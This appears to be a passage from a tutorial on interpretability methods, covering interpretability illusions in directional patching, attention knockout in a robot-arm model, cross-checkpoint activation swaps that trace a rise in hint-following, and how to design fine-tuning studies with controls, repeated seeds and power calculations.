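Now suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in part of its activation on 5, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The patch adds 2 to each of them, changing the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the variation in the useless first unit to switch on the second, which makes it falsely appear that the patched direction carries the input.

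They then found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that carries the order of the two names to the name movers, and trained one direction in a feed-forward activation and another in the running vector. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the names each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name now had the higher logit on average, as intended.

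| Activation in layer 8 | Whole activation patched | Trained direction patched | Trained direction without its inactive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Running vector | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward network, patching along the trained direction had a large effect, although patching the whole activation had a small opposite effect. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. For the direction trained in the running vector, most of the effect survived the same removal, which is some evidence that this direction was a real signal.

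Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the three-unit network, where describing the hidden units in rotated coordinates makes the illusory direction the real one.

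In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing every trained patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch is not trained, so its effect comes from the network. They proved that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects add up approximately to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole state's only if the rest has an opposite effect. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction trained to make the target answer more probable moved the output three times as far as patching the whole state did, so the rest must have moved it in the opposite direction by about twice the whole state's effect.

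This excess came mainly from the training objective, since most of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of changing the input instead of exceeding it. Even the more credible direction from Makelov and colleagues had a larger effect than the whole running vector, so its 140.7% probably includes some excess.

Inside the network, patching trained directions also had effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect, mostly by changing attention in later layers. So a trained patch can create an attention shift that the model would not produce on its own. When tracing how a model uses a document or an image, it is safer to start by patching whole vectors or whole heads.

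### A robot that attends to one place and reaches for another

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used attention knockout to explain a puzzling failure in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Its developers had fine-tuned it on demonstrations of simulated household tasks in which each object to be picked up always stood in the same place. The researchers swapped the requested object with another one, kept the instruction, and recorded where the gripper first closed. In 200 attempts, it closed on the moved object 29 times and at the object's old place 119 times. (They didn't count 14 closes on the object in two tasks where it now stood at a place familiar from other tasks, since the arm might have gone there out of habit.)

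However, the tokens of the object's name gave the moved object 6.4 times as much attention weight as an average part of the image, compared with 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. This attention also followed moved objects in the original vision-language model and after general robot training, so it persisted through both stages of training. In the related model $\pi_0$, it did not persist, and the arm never reached the moved object.

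There were two plausible explanations for why $\pi_{0.5}$ moved the arm to the old place. The model might locate the object but not use the location, or the location might pull the arm towards the object less strongly than a learned habit pulls it to the old place. If the habit has a strength of 3, the arm goes to the old place whether the object's pull is 0 or 2, and the name can attend to the object equally strongly in both cases. Attention weights don't measure the strength of either pull on the arm, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. Removing each influence in turn can show whether the model uses the location.

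In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction can reach the action tokens, which produce the arm's movements, by two routes. Image tokens can attend to the instruction and the action tokens can then attend to the image tokens, or the action tokens can attend to the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in every layer and head, without changing the images or the instruction. The last column gives the action tokens' attention to the moved object, relative to the same episode with nothing blocked.

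| Route blocked | Closed on moved object | Closed at old place | Attention to moved object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 1 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 0.54 |
| Direct from the instruction | 64 | 61 | 1.04 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | not reported |

Blocking the image route eliminated all 29 successful reaches, so the model had made some use of the object's location. The arm still went to the old place about as often as before, so the block hadn't simply disabled the arm. Blocking only the object's name had the same effect, which suggests that the name was what mattered on this route.

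Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of reaches toward the object, so that route had been steering the arm away from it. Blocking both routes removed almost all of the extra reaches, so they depended on the image route. The model was therefore using the object's location, but the direct route overrode it.

Attention reflected only one of these effects. It fell by almost half when the image route was blocked, but barely changed when blocking the direct route raised the reaches from 29 to 64. If the model with and without the direct route blocked had been checkpoints from before and after training, someone comparing attention would have reported no change in how the model used the image. Attention from the name to the object is an even less direct guide, because it brings information from the image into the instruction tokens, which the action tokens read by the direct route,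 and that route favoured the old place.

The two routes disagree only when the object is moved, so the original scenes did not reveal the conflict. In those scenes, the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. In a separate set of 250, it succeeded 249 times with the direct route blocked and 213 times with the image route blocked. When the object is in its original place, either route is usually enough, as with the two heads that copy the same city.

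Blocking a route could have side effects, so Zhang and colleagues also changed the information it carried. For the orange juice, they gave the action tokens an instruction for a different object while the image tokens kept the original one. The gripper then closed at the other object's usual place in 16 of 50 attempts. It never did so when the action tokens received the original instruction or no instruction. This is good evidence that the direct route carries a learned association between an object's name and a place.

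Attention still helped to show whether the model could find an object, while the interventions showed whether finding it affected the arm. The researchers built a method that strengthens the image route's effect on the arm and removes the direct route's, without further training. In a larger set of 500 attempts, where reaches were counted more loosely, the method raised the share of reaches from 22.0% to 52.6%. It helped with soup and butter, whose names attended to the right object, but not with barbecue sauce, whose name didn't.

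The two routes aren't fully separate, because the instruction tokens already contain information from the image, and the image tokens may also carry some of the habit. Zhang and colleagues applied the blocks only to fully trained models, so their results don't show when during training the direct route became the stronger one.

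## How can a change in reliance be traced to what training changed?

Interventions inside one checkpoint can show how the model uses a document or a hint, but not why it uses it more after training. To find out, researchers can copy part of the model between the checkpoints from before and after training and measure how much reliance changes. If giving the old model the new model's attention weights makes it rely on its documents almost as much as the new model does, those weights account for most of the difference.

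The part can be a set of parameters, such as a head's query matrix, or something the model computes while reading a prompt, such as attention weights, value vectors or a head's output. The model that supplies the part is the donor, and the model that gets it is the recipient. The transferred share is

$$M = \frac{R_{\text{recipient with part}} - R_{\text{recipient}}}{R_{\text{donor}} - R_{\text{recipient}}}$$

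Suppose reliance is 1.0 before training and 2.0 after it. If the old model reaches 1.6 with the new attention weights, $M$ is 0.6. If the new model falls to 1.5 with the old attention weights, it has moved halfway back, so $M$ is 0.5. $M$ is negative if the recipient moves away from the donor and above 1 if it moves past the donor. $M$ is unreliable when the checkpoints barely differ in reliance. With a gap of 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the numerator changes $M$ by 0.5, so researchers should first confirm that reliance changed.

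### Patching between models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of this method called cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same input and copies an activation from one to the other.

Researchers compared Llama-7B with two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. Each prompt listed which object was in each of seven boxes and asked what one box contained. The researchers assigned the objects and labels at random, so the answer could come only from the prompt. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and both fine-tuned versions were right 82% of the time. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

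In Llama-7B, 72 heads could do the task as well as the full model when all the other heads were ablated. Some of these heads work out the position of the right object in the list, some pass that position on, and the last group attends to the object and copies its name. Copying the last group's outputs from either version fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, so $M$ was about 1. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy considerably.

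The original model could use the fine-tuned models' activations even though training could have changed how the heads encode information. But the result doesn't show whether the heads' attention weights or their value vectors improved. The last group's outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier parts of the model. Prakash and colleagues copied activations in only one direction, from the fine-tuned models into the original, which can give a misleading share.

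### Why both directions are needed

In the earlier invented example, a head's contribution is its attention weight on the document multiplied by the logits it adds per unit of attention. This time, training doubles both numbers.

| | Weight on document | Logits per unit of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| New model | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Old model with new attention | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
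| New model with old attention | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

Training raised the contribution by 1.2. Giving the old model the new attention adds 0.4, which is 33% of the gain. Giving the new model the old attention takes away 0.8, or 67% of it. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the gain has three parts:

$$1.2 = \underbrace{0.2 \times 2}_{\text{attention alone}} + \underbrace{0.2 \times 2}_{\text{values alone}} + \underbrace{0.2 \times 2}_{\text{both together}}$$

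The last part of the gain appears only when both changes are present. Adding the new attention to the old model doesn't produce it, and removing the new attention from the new model eliminates it. The attention shift would therefore produce a third of the gain by itself, but removing it loses two thirds. The same is true of the change in values, so the shares measured by removal add up to 133%.

The order can also be reversed by removing the new attention instead of adding it. If the new attention and the new values can each produce the whole gain alone, adding the new attention gives an $M$ of 1 and removing it gives an $M$ of 0.

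Statisticians study the same problem as causal mediation. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this analysis to language models, with a change to the text as the treatment and an internal component as the mediator, the role that aspirin plays in the example. One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the change was to replace "she" with "he". They measured three effects on the model's continuation:

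- The total effect is the result of changing the word.
- The natural indirect effect is the result of keeping "she" but giving the model the attention weights it would have had with "he".
- The natural direct effect is the result of changing the word but keeping the original attention weights.

In GPT-2 small, giving ten heads their new weights had as much effect as giving all 144 heads theirs, partly because many of the other heads reduced the effect.

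When researchers exchange parts between checkpoints, training is the treatment, attention is the mediator and reliance is the outcome. In the example above, the total effect is 1.2, and the indirect and direct effects are 0.4 each. The two shares are then

$$M_{\text{adding}} = \frac{\text{indirect}}{\text{total}} = 0.33, \qquad M_{\text{removing}} = 1 - \frac{\text{direct}}{\text{total}} = 0.67$$

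Measurements in the two directions agree only if the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that this was approximately true of their models, which surprised them because neural networks are nonlinear. The part of the effect that needs both changes may therefore often be small, but confirming this requires measuring both directions.

### Swapping attention between two training stages

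*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) used such an exchange to test whether an attention shift caused a change in behaviour. The input source was a hint towards a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, such as "I think the answer is B." The paper measured susceptibility, how much the hint raises the probability of the option it names. This is a deletion test, but there is no particular reason to expect irrelevant extra text to favour the named option, so susceptibility mostly reflects the hint's content.

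The study covered two families of open models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The last stage, which follows direct preference optimization (DPO), is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Susceptibility rose from the DPO checkpoint to the final one in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the Tulu model with 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had changed its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter model, so the comparison had little to detect.

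To trace the rise in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the researchers ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded every attention weight. They then ran each checkpoint again with the other's attention weights in six middle layers, for all heads and all tokens, changing nothing else. Elhage and colleagues had imagined a similar experiment with frozen attention patterns. The researchers also swapped the queries, keys and values separately. Each cell in the table gives $M$ for the two directions.

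| What the recipient gets in the six layers | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Queries only | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Keys only | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

Swapping the attention weights moved susceptibility 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, and the models that received them still answered correctly when there was no hint. The effect was almost the same in both directions, so little of the rise seems to depend on combining the new attention with the other changes. This is good causal evidence that changes in attention produced most of the rise.

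The values matter as well. Swapping them in Tulu moved about a third of the gap, while Gupta and colleagues had expected less than 0.3.

In Tulu, adding one fixed vector per layer to the queries had about the same effect as swapping the queries for each prompt separately. For each of the six layers, the researchers averaged the difference between the two checkpoints' queries at the final token and added that average to the recipient's queries. This gave an $M$ of 0.51 and 0.50. In OLMo, the same method gave only 0.23 and 0.24, so more of the query change there depends on the prompt.

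These experiments used 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo, with one pair of checkpoints for each model. The gaps between checkpoints in the hint's effect were also small. On a smaller set of similar questions, the hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 6 percentage points more after reinforcement learning than before it. If the gap was about the same here, an $M$ of 0.72 corresponds to a little over 4 percentage points.

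### A control that failed

Swapping attention in any six layers might disturb the model enough to change its answers, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped attention in randomly chosen layers as controls. They decided beforehand that swapping the middle layers had to change susceptibility more than twice as much as the strongest control.

Tulu failed this test because two random sets of layers moved susceptibility 63% to 74% of the way, as far as the middle layers did. Both sets included layer 17, which contains a head that contributes strongly to hint-following. Random sets without any of the relevant layers moved it between −29% and 14% of the way.

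The researchers then planned a second round, in which swapping attention in layer 17 alone gave $M$ values of 0.68 and 0.64, and swapping it together with the six middle layers gave 0.88 and 0.89. They also drew 20 new random sets of layers for each model, excluding every layer they already thought was involved. All 80 resulting values were between −0.3 and 0.3.

The swap's effect is specific to a region of the model, but that region is larger than the six chosen layers. The separate shares of the gap for layer 17 and the middle layers add up to about 1.4, but swapping both together moved less than 0.9 of it. The two swaps probably change parts of the same route, since changing attention in the middle layers also changes the vectors that layer 17 receives, and therefore its attention.

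The second round is weaker evidence than a new experiment because it used the same questions on which the researchers had noticed layer 17. A test on two other types of hint gives some independent support. One of the four combinations of model and hint type had no clear gap to explain. In the other three, swapping the middle layers' attention gave an $M$ of 0.48 to 0.78, and 45 of 48 control values were below 0.3 in absolute value. The paper lists 13 preset rules that its results did not meet, including the one in Tulu, which makes it easier to judge how far to trust the other results.

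### The heads that look at the hint

Someone looking for signs of hint-following would probably start with the heads that attend to the hint. Gupta and colleagues identified three such heads, which they call readers, in each model. A reader's largest attention weight from the final token usually falls on the letter of the hinted option. The share of questions on which this happens, which they call the reader attention rate, generally rose during reinforcement learning.

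To test whether that rise mattered, they multiplied attention to the hint by a constant, chosen to make one checkpoint's readers attend to the hinted letter about as often as the other's did. They did this either in the readers or in the six layers below them, which changes the readers' input. Both methods brought the readers' attention close to the target, but they affected behaviour very differently. The cells again give $M$ for the two directions.

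| Where they scaled attention to the hint | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers | −0.06, −0.07 | 0.40, 0.42 |
| Six middle layers | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.92 |

In Tulu, scaling attention in the readers did not move susceptibility any closer to the other checkpoint's level, while scaling attention in the middle layers closed almost the whole gap. A larger run on the readers alone gave similar results, with an $M$ of −0.04 and −0.09 in Tulu and 0.36 and 0.37 in OLMo. The readers' attention to the hinted letter did shift in Tulu, but that shift did not cause the change in behaviour.

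The rise in attention to the hinted letter may partly have resulted from the model choosing that option more often. The hinted letter also appears among the answer options, and a head can attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it. On questions with no hint, when the model chose the option that the hint would have named, the reader heads attended most to that option's letter in 22% to 47% of cases. When the model answered correctly, they attended most to that letter in only 4% of cases. If training makes a model choose hinted options more often for any reason, this kind of attention will rise too.

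Total attention to the hint's text avoids some of this problem, but it tracked reliance less well. From the DPO checkpoint to the final one, the share of the readers' attention that went to the hint rose by 0.024 in Tulu and fell by 0.009 in OLMo. Both changes were statistically clear. Susceptibility rose in both models, so using attention to measure reliance would have led to the wrong conclusion that OLMo had come to rely slightly less on hints.

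In OLMo, reinforcement learning slightly reduced the readers' attention to the hint, but the researchers scaled it up in the DPO checkpoint to make that checkpoint behave more like the final one. An $M$ of about 0.4 therefore shows that this attention can affect the answer, but not that training produced the gain by changing it. Swapping recorded attention weights avoids this problem because the recipient gets exactly the pattern that training produced.

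### Where the difference started

Swapping attention weights shows where a difference between checkpoints passes through the model, but training may have created it elsewhere. A head in layer 12 computes its attention from vectors that the first 11 layers produced. If training had changed only a feed-forward network in layer 3, the attention weights in layer 12 could still differ between checkpoints and carry the effect of that change.

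Copying parameters between models, rather than activations, tests where training made the relevant change. Gupta and colleagues did this for an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, using questions on which a related model had followed the hint. They replaced Tulu's query and output matrices with the base model's, either in the heads most involved in hint-following or in a whole attention layer. Tulu then chose the hinted option on 81% to 82% of questions, compared with 80% before, so the changes to those matrices during fine-tuning apparently did not cause the difference in hint-following.

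Copying parameters in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model to the base model, showed that parameters elsewhere could matter. Copying the first 12 layers raised the rate at which the base model chose the hinted option from 21% to 90%. Copying only the feed-forward networks of the first two layers raised it to 57%.

However, much of this change was probably due to the chat template. In chat format, the base model answered only 3% of these questions correctly without a hint, so it had few right answers to give up. With the copied layers, it answered 72% correctly. The researchers therefore also compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions in plain text, which both can read. Fine-tuning significantly reduced how often four of them gave up a right answer for the hinted one. OLMo's rate rose from 33% to 43%, but the rise was not significant when the researchers scored written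 answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

Most of the later rise came through attention in the middle layers. But because no parameters were copied between the DPO and final checkpoints, it is unclear which parameters reinforcement learning changed to produce the rise.

The middle layers already affected hint-following before any of this training. In the base model behind Tulu, increasing these layers' attention to the hint from zero to four times its normal level steadily raised susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.23. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

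### A direction that existed before training

Researchers can also exchange a single direction in the space of a model's internal vectors. Using prompts without hints, Gupta and colleagues computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' vectors at layer 12 and added it to the base model. On 120 questions, the base model then chose the hinted option 87% of the time, up from 18%. The fine-tuned model did so 78% of the time, which gives an $M$ of about 1.15. A random direction had no such effect. The altered model still differed from the fine-tuned one in other ways, since without a hint it answered only 40% of these questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

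*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* uses a more demanding approach, choosing the direction before any training. It compares nine recipes for training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The test uses 1,089 facts that the starting model could recall, and each prompt contradicts one of them. The score is the share of answers that followed the prompt, among those that followed either the prompt or memory.

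| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.558 |
| Reinforcement learning (five variants) | 0.563 to 0.595 |
| Supervised, no conflicting evidence | 0.583 |
| Supervised, mixture with some conflicts | 0.602 |
| Supervised, mostly conflicts | 0.620 |
| DPO on conflicts | 0.646 |

DPO had a much larger effect on questions like those in its training data, where the score rose from 0.586 to 0.964. The recipes differ in data and amount of training as well as objective, so the table can't be used to rank the objectives themselves.

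The reinforcement learning variants used GRPO, a method that scores several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Their small gains could mean that training had almost no effect on reliance, or that the study was too small to detect one. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect as large as a chosen limit. They set the limit at ±0.044, the amount by which supervised training on conflicts had beaten its control.

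They repeated two of the GRPO variants with four random seeds. The average gains were 0.006 and 0.017, and both passed the test, so an effect as large as 0.044 is unlikely in either case. The other three variants had one run each, so their small effects are less certain. The main variant's score on the question-answering task it was rewarded for rose from 0.442 to 0.563, so training had not simply failed.

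GRPO probably had no effect partly because in 61% of the training groups, no response had an advantage over the others, so there was nothing to reinforce. But first teaching the model to give the prompt's answer more often barely changed that figure, and GRPO then added only 0.001. The result is therefore specific to these recipes and doesn't conflict with the rise in hint-following that reinforcement learning produced in Tulu and OLMo.

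To test whether training had changed which heads the model relies on, the researchers ablated each of the 336 heads, one at a time, in the starting model and in six of the trained models. In each trained model, seven or eight of the eight most important heads were the same as in the starting model. Two random sets of eight would share about 0.2 heads on average. None of these heads were among the top eight for a task that needs only memory, so they aren't simply heads that matter for every task.

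The overlap does not explain why reliance increased, though. Both GRPO-trained models tested also shared all eight heads with the starting model, even though their reliance had hardly changed. The same heads can remain the most important while training changes how strongly they act or what they copy.

The direction provides more specific evidence. In the starting model, the researchers took the average vector at layer 21 when the model followed the prompt and subtracted the average when it followed memory. Adding this direction to the starting model raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 0.467 to 0.569 on 137 questions. DPO raised it to 0.759, so the direction reproduced about 35% of DPO's increase ($M = 0.35$). Adding more of the direction raised $M$ to 0.40 but exceeded the researchers' limit for side effects on the model's other predictions.

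The removal test is harder to interpret. The table compares subtracting the direction with subtracting a random direction of the same length.

| Trained model | Random direction subtracted | Starting model's direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.701 | 0.425 |
| Supervised, mostly conflicts | 0.672 | 0.267 |

The paper describes this as suppressing the gains from training, but both final figures are below 0.467, the starting model's share on a slightly different set of questions. Subtracting the direction therefore seems to suppress following the prompt in general, including any the model did before training. The subtracted vectors were also large, about half as long as a typical vector at that layer. Subtracting the same amount from the starting model would help show whether the gain depended on the direction. If the gap between the two models closed, it probably did. If both fell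 by the same amount, the gain would have come from something else.

During DPO, the measured direction stayed almost parallel to the original (cosine similarity at least 0.968), while the score on the DPO-like questions rose from 0.577 to 0.932 in the first fifth of training. This fits the idea that training amplified an existing signal. But similar directions can have different effects. Gupta and colleagues tested another direction whose cosine similarity to their fine-tuning direction was about 0.7, and it produced hint-following on only 28% of questions, compared with 87% for the fine-tuning direction.

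*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* also describes a scoring error that could affect any of these experiments. Suppose a model follows the prompt on 60 questions and its memory on 40, for a score of 0.6. After an intervention, it follows the prompt on 45 and its memory on 30, and gives neither answer on 25. The score is still 0.6 because it leaves out those 25 questions, even though a quarter of the prompt-following answers are gone. The researchers therefore fixed the set of questions before intervening and divided by all of them. In one case, this changed the measured effect from −0.040 to −0.162.

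### Do the important parts stay in place?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the components responsible for a task move during fine-tuning. They trained Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic, logic and judging film reviews. At each step, they measured the causal effect $I(e)$ of every connection $e$ between components, by replacing what passed along it with its value from another input. Their circuit distance adds up the changes:

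$$\text{CD} = \sum_{e} \left| I_{\text{after}}(e) - I_{\text{before}}(e) \right|$$

The distance grew during training, usually more in attention than in feed-forward networks. On a task that requires continuing a repeated pattern, it was 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ for attention and 0.84 × 10⁻⁵ for the feed-forward networks. It also grew on three sets of questions that Mistral-7B had answered perfectly before training, although accuracy on them fell by 3 to 7 points, so behaviour had changed somewhat too. On one of these sets, which covered gendered pronouns, the feed-forward networks changed slightly more than attention did.

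These results conflict less with stable heads than the word "move" suggests, because the circuit distance grows both when the circuit shifts to different connections and when existing connections get stronger. If training doubles the effect of every connection, the distance is large, but the most important connections are the same as before, and a study of the top eight heads would find no change.

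The distance also includes measurement noise. Chen and colleagues checked how well circuits from two random samples of the same data agreed. For the repeated-pattern task, the rank correlation was 0.66 for attention and 0.85 for the feed-forward networks. Attention connections are harder to measure consistently, which could account for part of their larger distance.

Some components first become important during training. In the box task, the same 72 heads alone reached accuracies of 0.73 and 0.72 in the two arithmetic models, compared with 0.82 for the full models. When Prakash and colleagues searched those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72, and the original heads kept their roles.

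Chen and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found before training shows which parts need to be trained. They trained only the 800 components that had mattered most for arithmetic in the starting model, and this worked no better than training 800 random components. Choosing the components from a model that had been through ordinary fine-tuning worked better. A researcher who exchanges only the parts that mattered before training could therefore get a low $M$ because the change happened elsewhere.

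## What study would establish that fine-tuning increased reliance on a source?

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on questions with relevant documents attached, then claims that the training made the model rely more on its documents. The team swaps each test document for one with a different answer and finds that reliance rose from 1.0 to 1.8 after training. Including the documents in training is only one possible cause of that rise. Training on the questions alone might have caused it, the team might have had a lucky run, or the model might have become more confident about everything it reads. A convincing study rules out these other explanations one at a time. It examines attention only after establishing that reliance rose, because attention would help explain the rise.

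### Choosing the measure before training

A team that can choose among many sources, replacements and scores after seeing the results will probably find a rise somewhere. If training affected none of 20 independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The team should therefore write down the source, the replacement, the score and the smallest change that would matter before training.

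In this case the source is the document, and the replacement is the same document with only the deciding fact changed. The score needs more thought, because a model that is already nearly certain has little room to move. One option is to measure reliance in log-odds instead of log-probabilities:

$$\text{log-odds}(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

The result can depend on this choice. For example, the odds of the original answer might be 4 to 1 with the original document and 1.5 to 1 with the replacement, and training might multiply both by 8.

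| Effect of swapping the document | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Difference in log-probability | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Reliance fell by about three quarters when measured as a difference in probability, but did not change when measured as a difference in log-odds. Both figures are correct. The difference in probability is how much less often the model would give the original answer after a swap. The difference in log-odds is how strongly the document shifts the model toward an answer, regardless of how likely that answer was to begin with. Psychologists have the same problem with yes-or-no judgments, and *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* points out that two influences can add up on one scale and appear to interact on another.

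Average log-odds have a weakness too, because a few near-certain answers can dominate them. Going from a probability of 0.999 to 0.9999 counts about as much as going from 0.5 to 0.91. The safest conclusion is one that holds in both probabilities and log-odds. The figures for the imaginary team are in log-odds.

### Testing every checkpoint the same way

The team should give every checkpoint the same questions, documents, replacements and prompt format, and score the same candidate answers each time. Otherwise a change in how the model writes can look like a change in what it uses.

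In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions they compared seemed to have lost some common sense, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. The models had kept the ability but changed how they expressed it.

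Training can also make reliance appear to rise by changing the format of a model's answers. If a model gives a readable answer to 60% of questions before training and 90% after it, and follows the document in two thirds of its readable answers both times, the share of all questions on which it follows the document rises from 40% to 60%. Scoring the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers avoids most of this problem.

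### Adding a control arm

Fine-tuning on the questions could raise reliance even if the documents taught the model nothing. The model might learn what kind of answer is wanted, for example, and then react more sharply to any evidence for one. To find out, the team trains a second copy of the starting model on the same questions and answers, but with irrelevant documents of the same length. Reliance in this control arm reaches 1.5, so the relevance of the documents accounts for only 0.3 of the 0.8:

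$$(1.8 - 1.0) - (1.5 - 1.0) = 1.8 - 1.5 = 0.3$$

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. If they use it to compare wages in states that did and did not raise the minimum wage, they have to assume that wages in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that this assumption often depends on the scale, so it may hold for wages but fail for their logarithms. Random assignment removes this problem, and a single comparison between the groups is then enough.

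Fine-tuning is close to that ideal because both arms start from the same checkpoint and the team decides which one gets relevant documents. The 1.0 therefore cancels, which it would not do in a comparison of released models that started from different checkpoints.

The starting value is still worth measuring, because reliance can fall as well as rise in the control arm. If reliance had stayed at 1.0 with relevant documents and dropped to 0.7 in the control arm, the difference would still be 0.3, but neither model would rely on its documents more than before. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied only the relevance of the training documents. The gap in accuracy between supporting and conflicting documents was 18.0 to 42.8 points wider with eight relevant documents than with none, depending on model size. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from a rise in one arm or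 a fall in the other.

This is one of the better controls in the literature on context use, but the researchers describe repeated seeds only for the models they pretrained, not for these fine-tuned ones. They also measured the attention shift against a different control, a model trained without any documents, so the attention and reliance results come from different comparisons.

A good control changes only the factor being tested. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of memorization, fine-tuned vision-language models on screenshots that contained a code. The code was visible in one arm and covered in another, while the instruction, target response and number of updates stayed the same. A study of reliance on images could use the same method. Researchers should also check that the models in both arms changed by a similar amount, since a control that barely trained would leave reliance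 near 1.0 regardless of the documents' effect.

A control can show that most of an apparent gain has another cause. Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Concept-Grounded Attention*, gave a small language model a module for attending to concepts related to each question. After three passes through the training data, the module had raised F1 (here, overlap with the correct answer) from 0.188 to 0.221. When they trained and tested it with concepts taken from other questions, F1 still reached 0.213. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on which concepts the model received, and probably came from the extra trainable parameters.

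A control can also be an outlier. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on data that makes them misbehave with controls fine-tuned on harmless data that uses the same prompts. One control, Ministral-3-14B fine-tuned on secure code, shifted in behaviour by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Someone who had tested only that model would have overestimated how much harmless data changes behaviour.

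### Repeating the training

So far the imaginary team has one run of each kind, so the 0.3 could be due to chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and accuracy on 1,000 Greek questions was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The runs differed by up to 7.7 points, while the usual margin of error for that many questions is about 3.4 points. The difference was also larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

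A claim about training needs a margin of error that shows how much the score might change if someone trained the model again. A margin based on test questions shows only how much the score might change with other questions. The training run is therefore the unit to count. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) states this rule and treats several checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run. In one experiment by Duggal and colleagues, all three seeds gave identical results because training adjusted only two numbers, so counting the seeds separately would have turned 197 independent questions into 591 observations.

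Now let the team train five copies of each arm.

| Reliance after training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Irrelevant documents | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The averages are the same as before, but the 95% interval for the difference of 0.3 now runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. The team can no longer say that relevant documents raised reliance more than irrelevant ones did. It can still say that reliance rose from its starting value, because the interval for that rise is 0.4 to 1.2. If the standard deviation had been only 0.1 in each arm, the interval for the difference would have been 0.15 to 0.45, and the team could still have concluded that relevant documents raised reliance more.

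Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of runs each arm needs:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. This many runs gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the conventional 5% significance level. For their largest effect, 6.3 points, they would have needed about 11 runs per arm. The imaginary team would need about 19 per arm.

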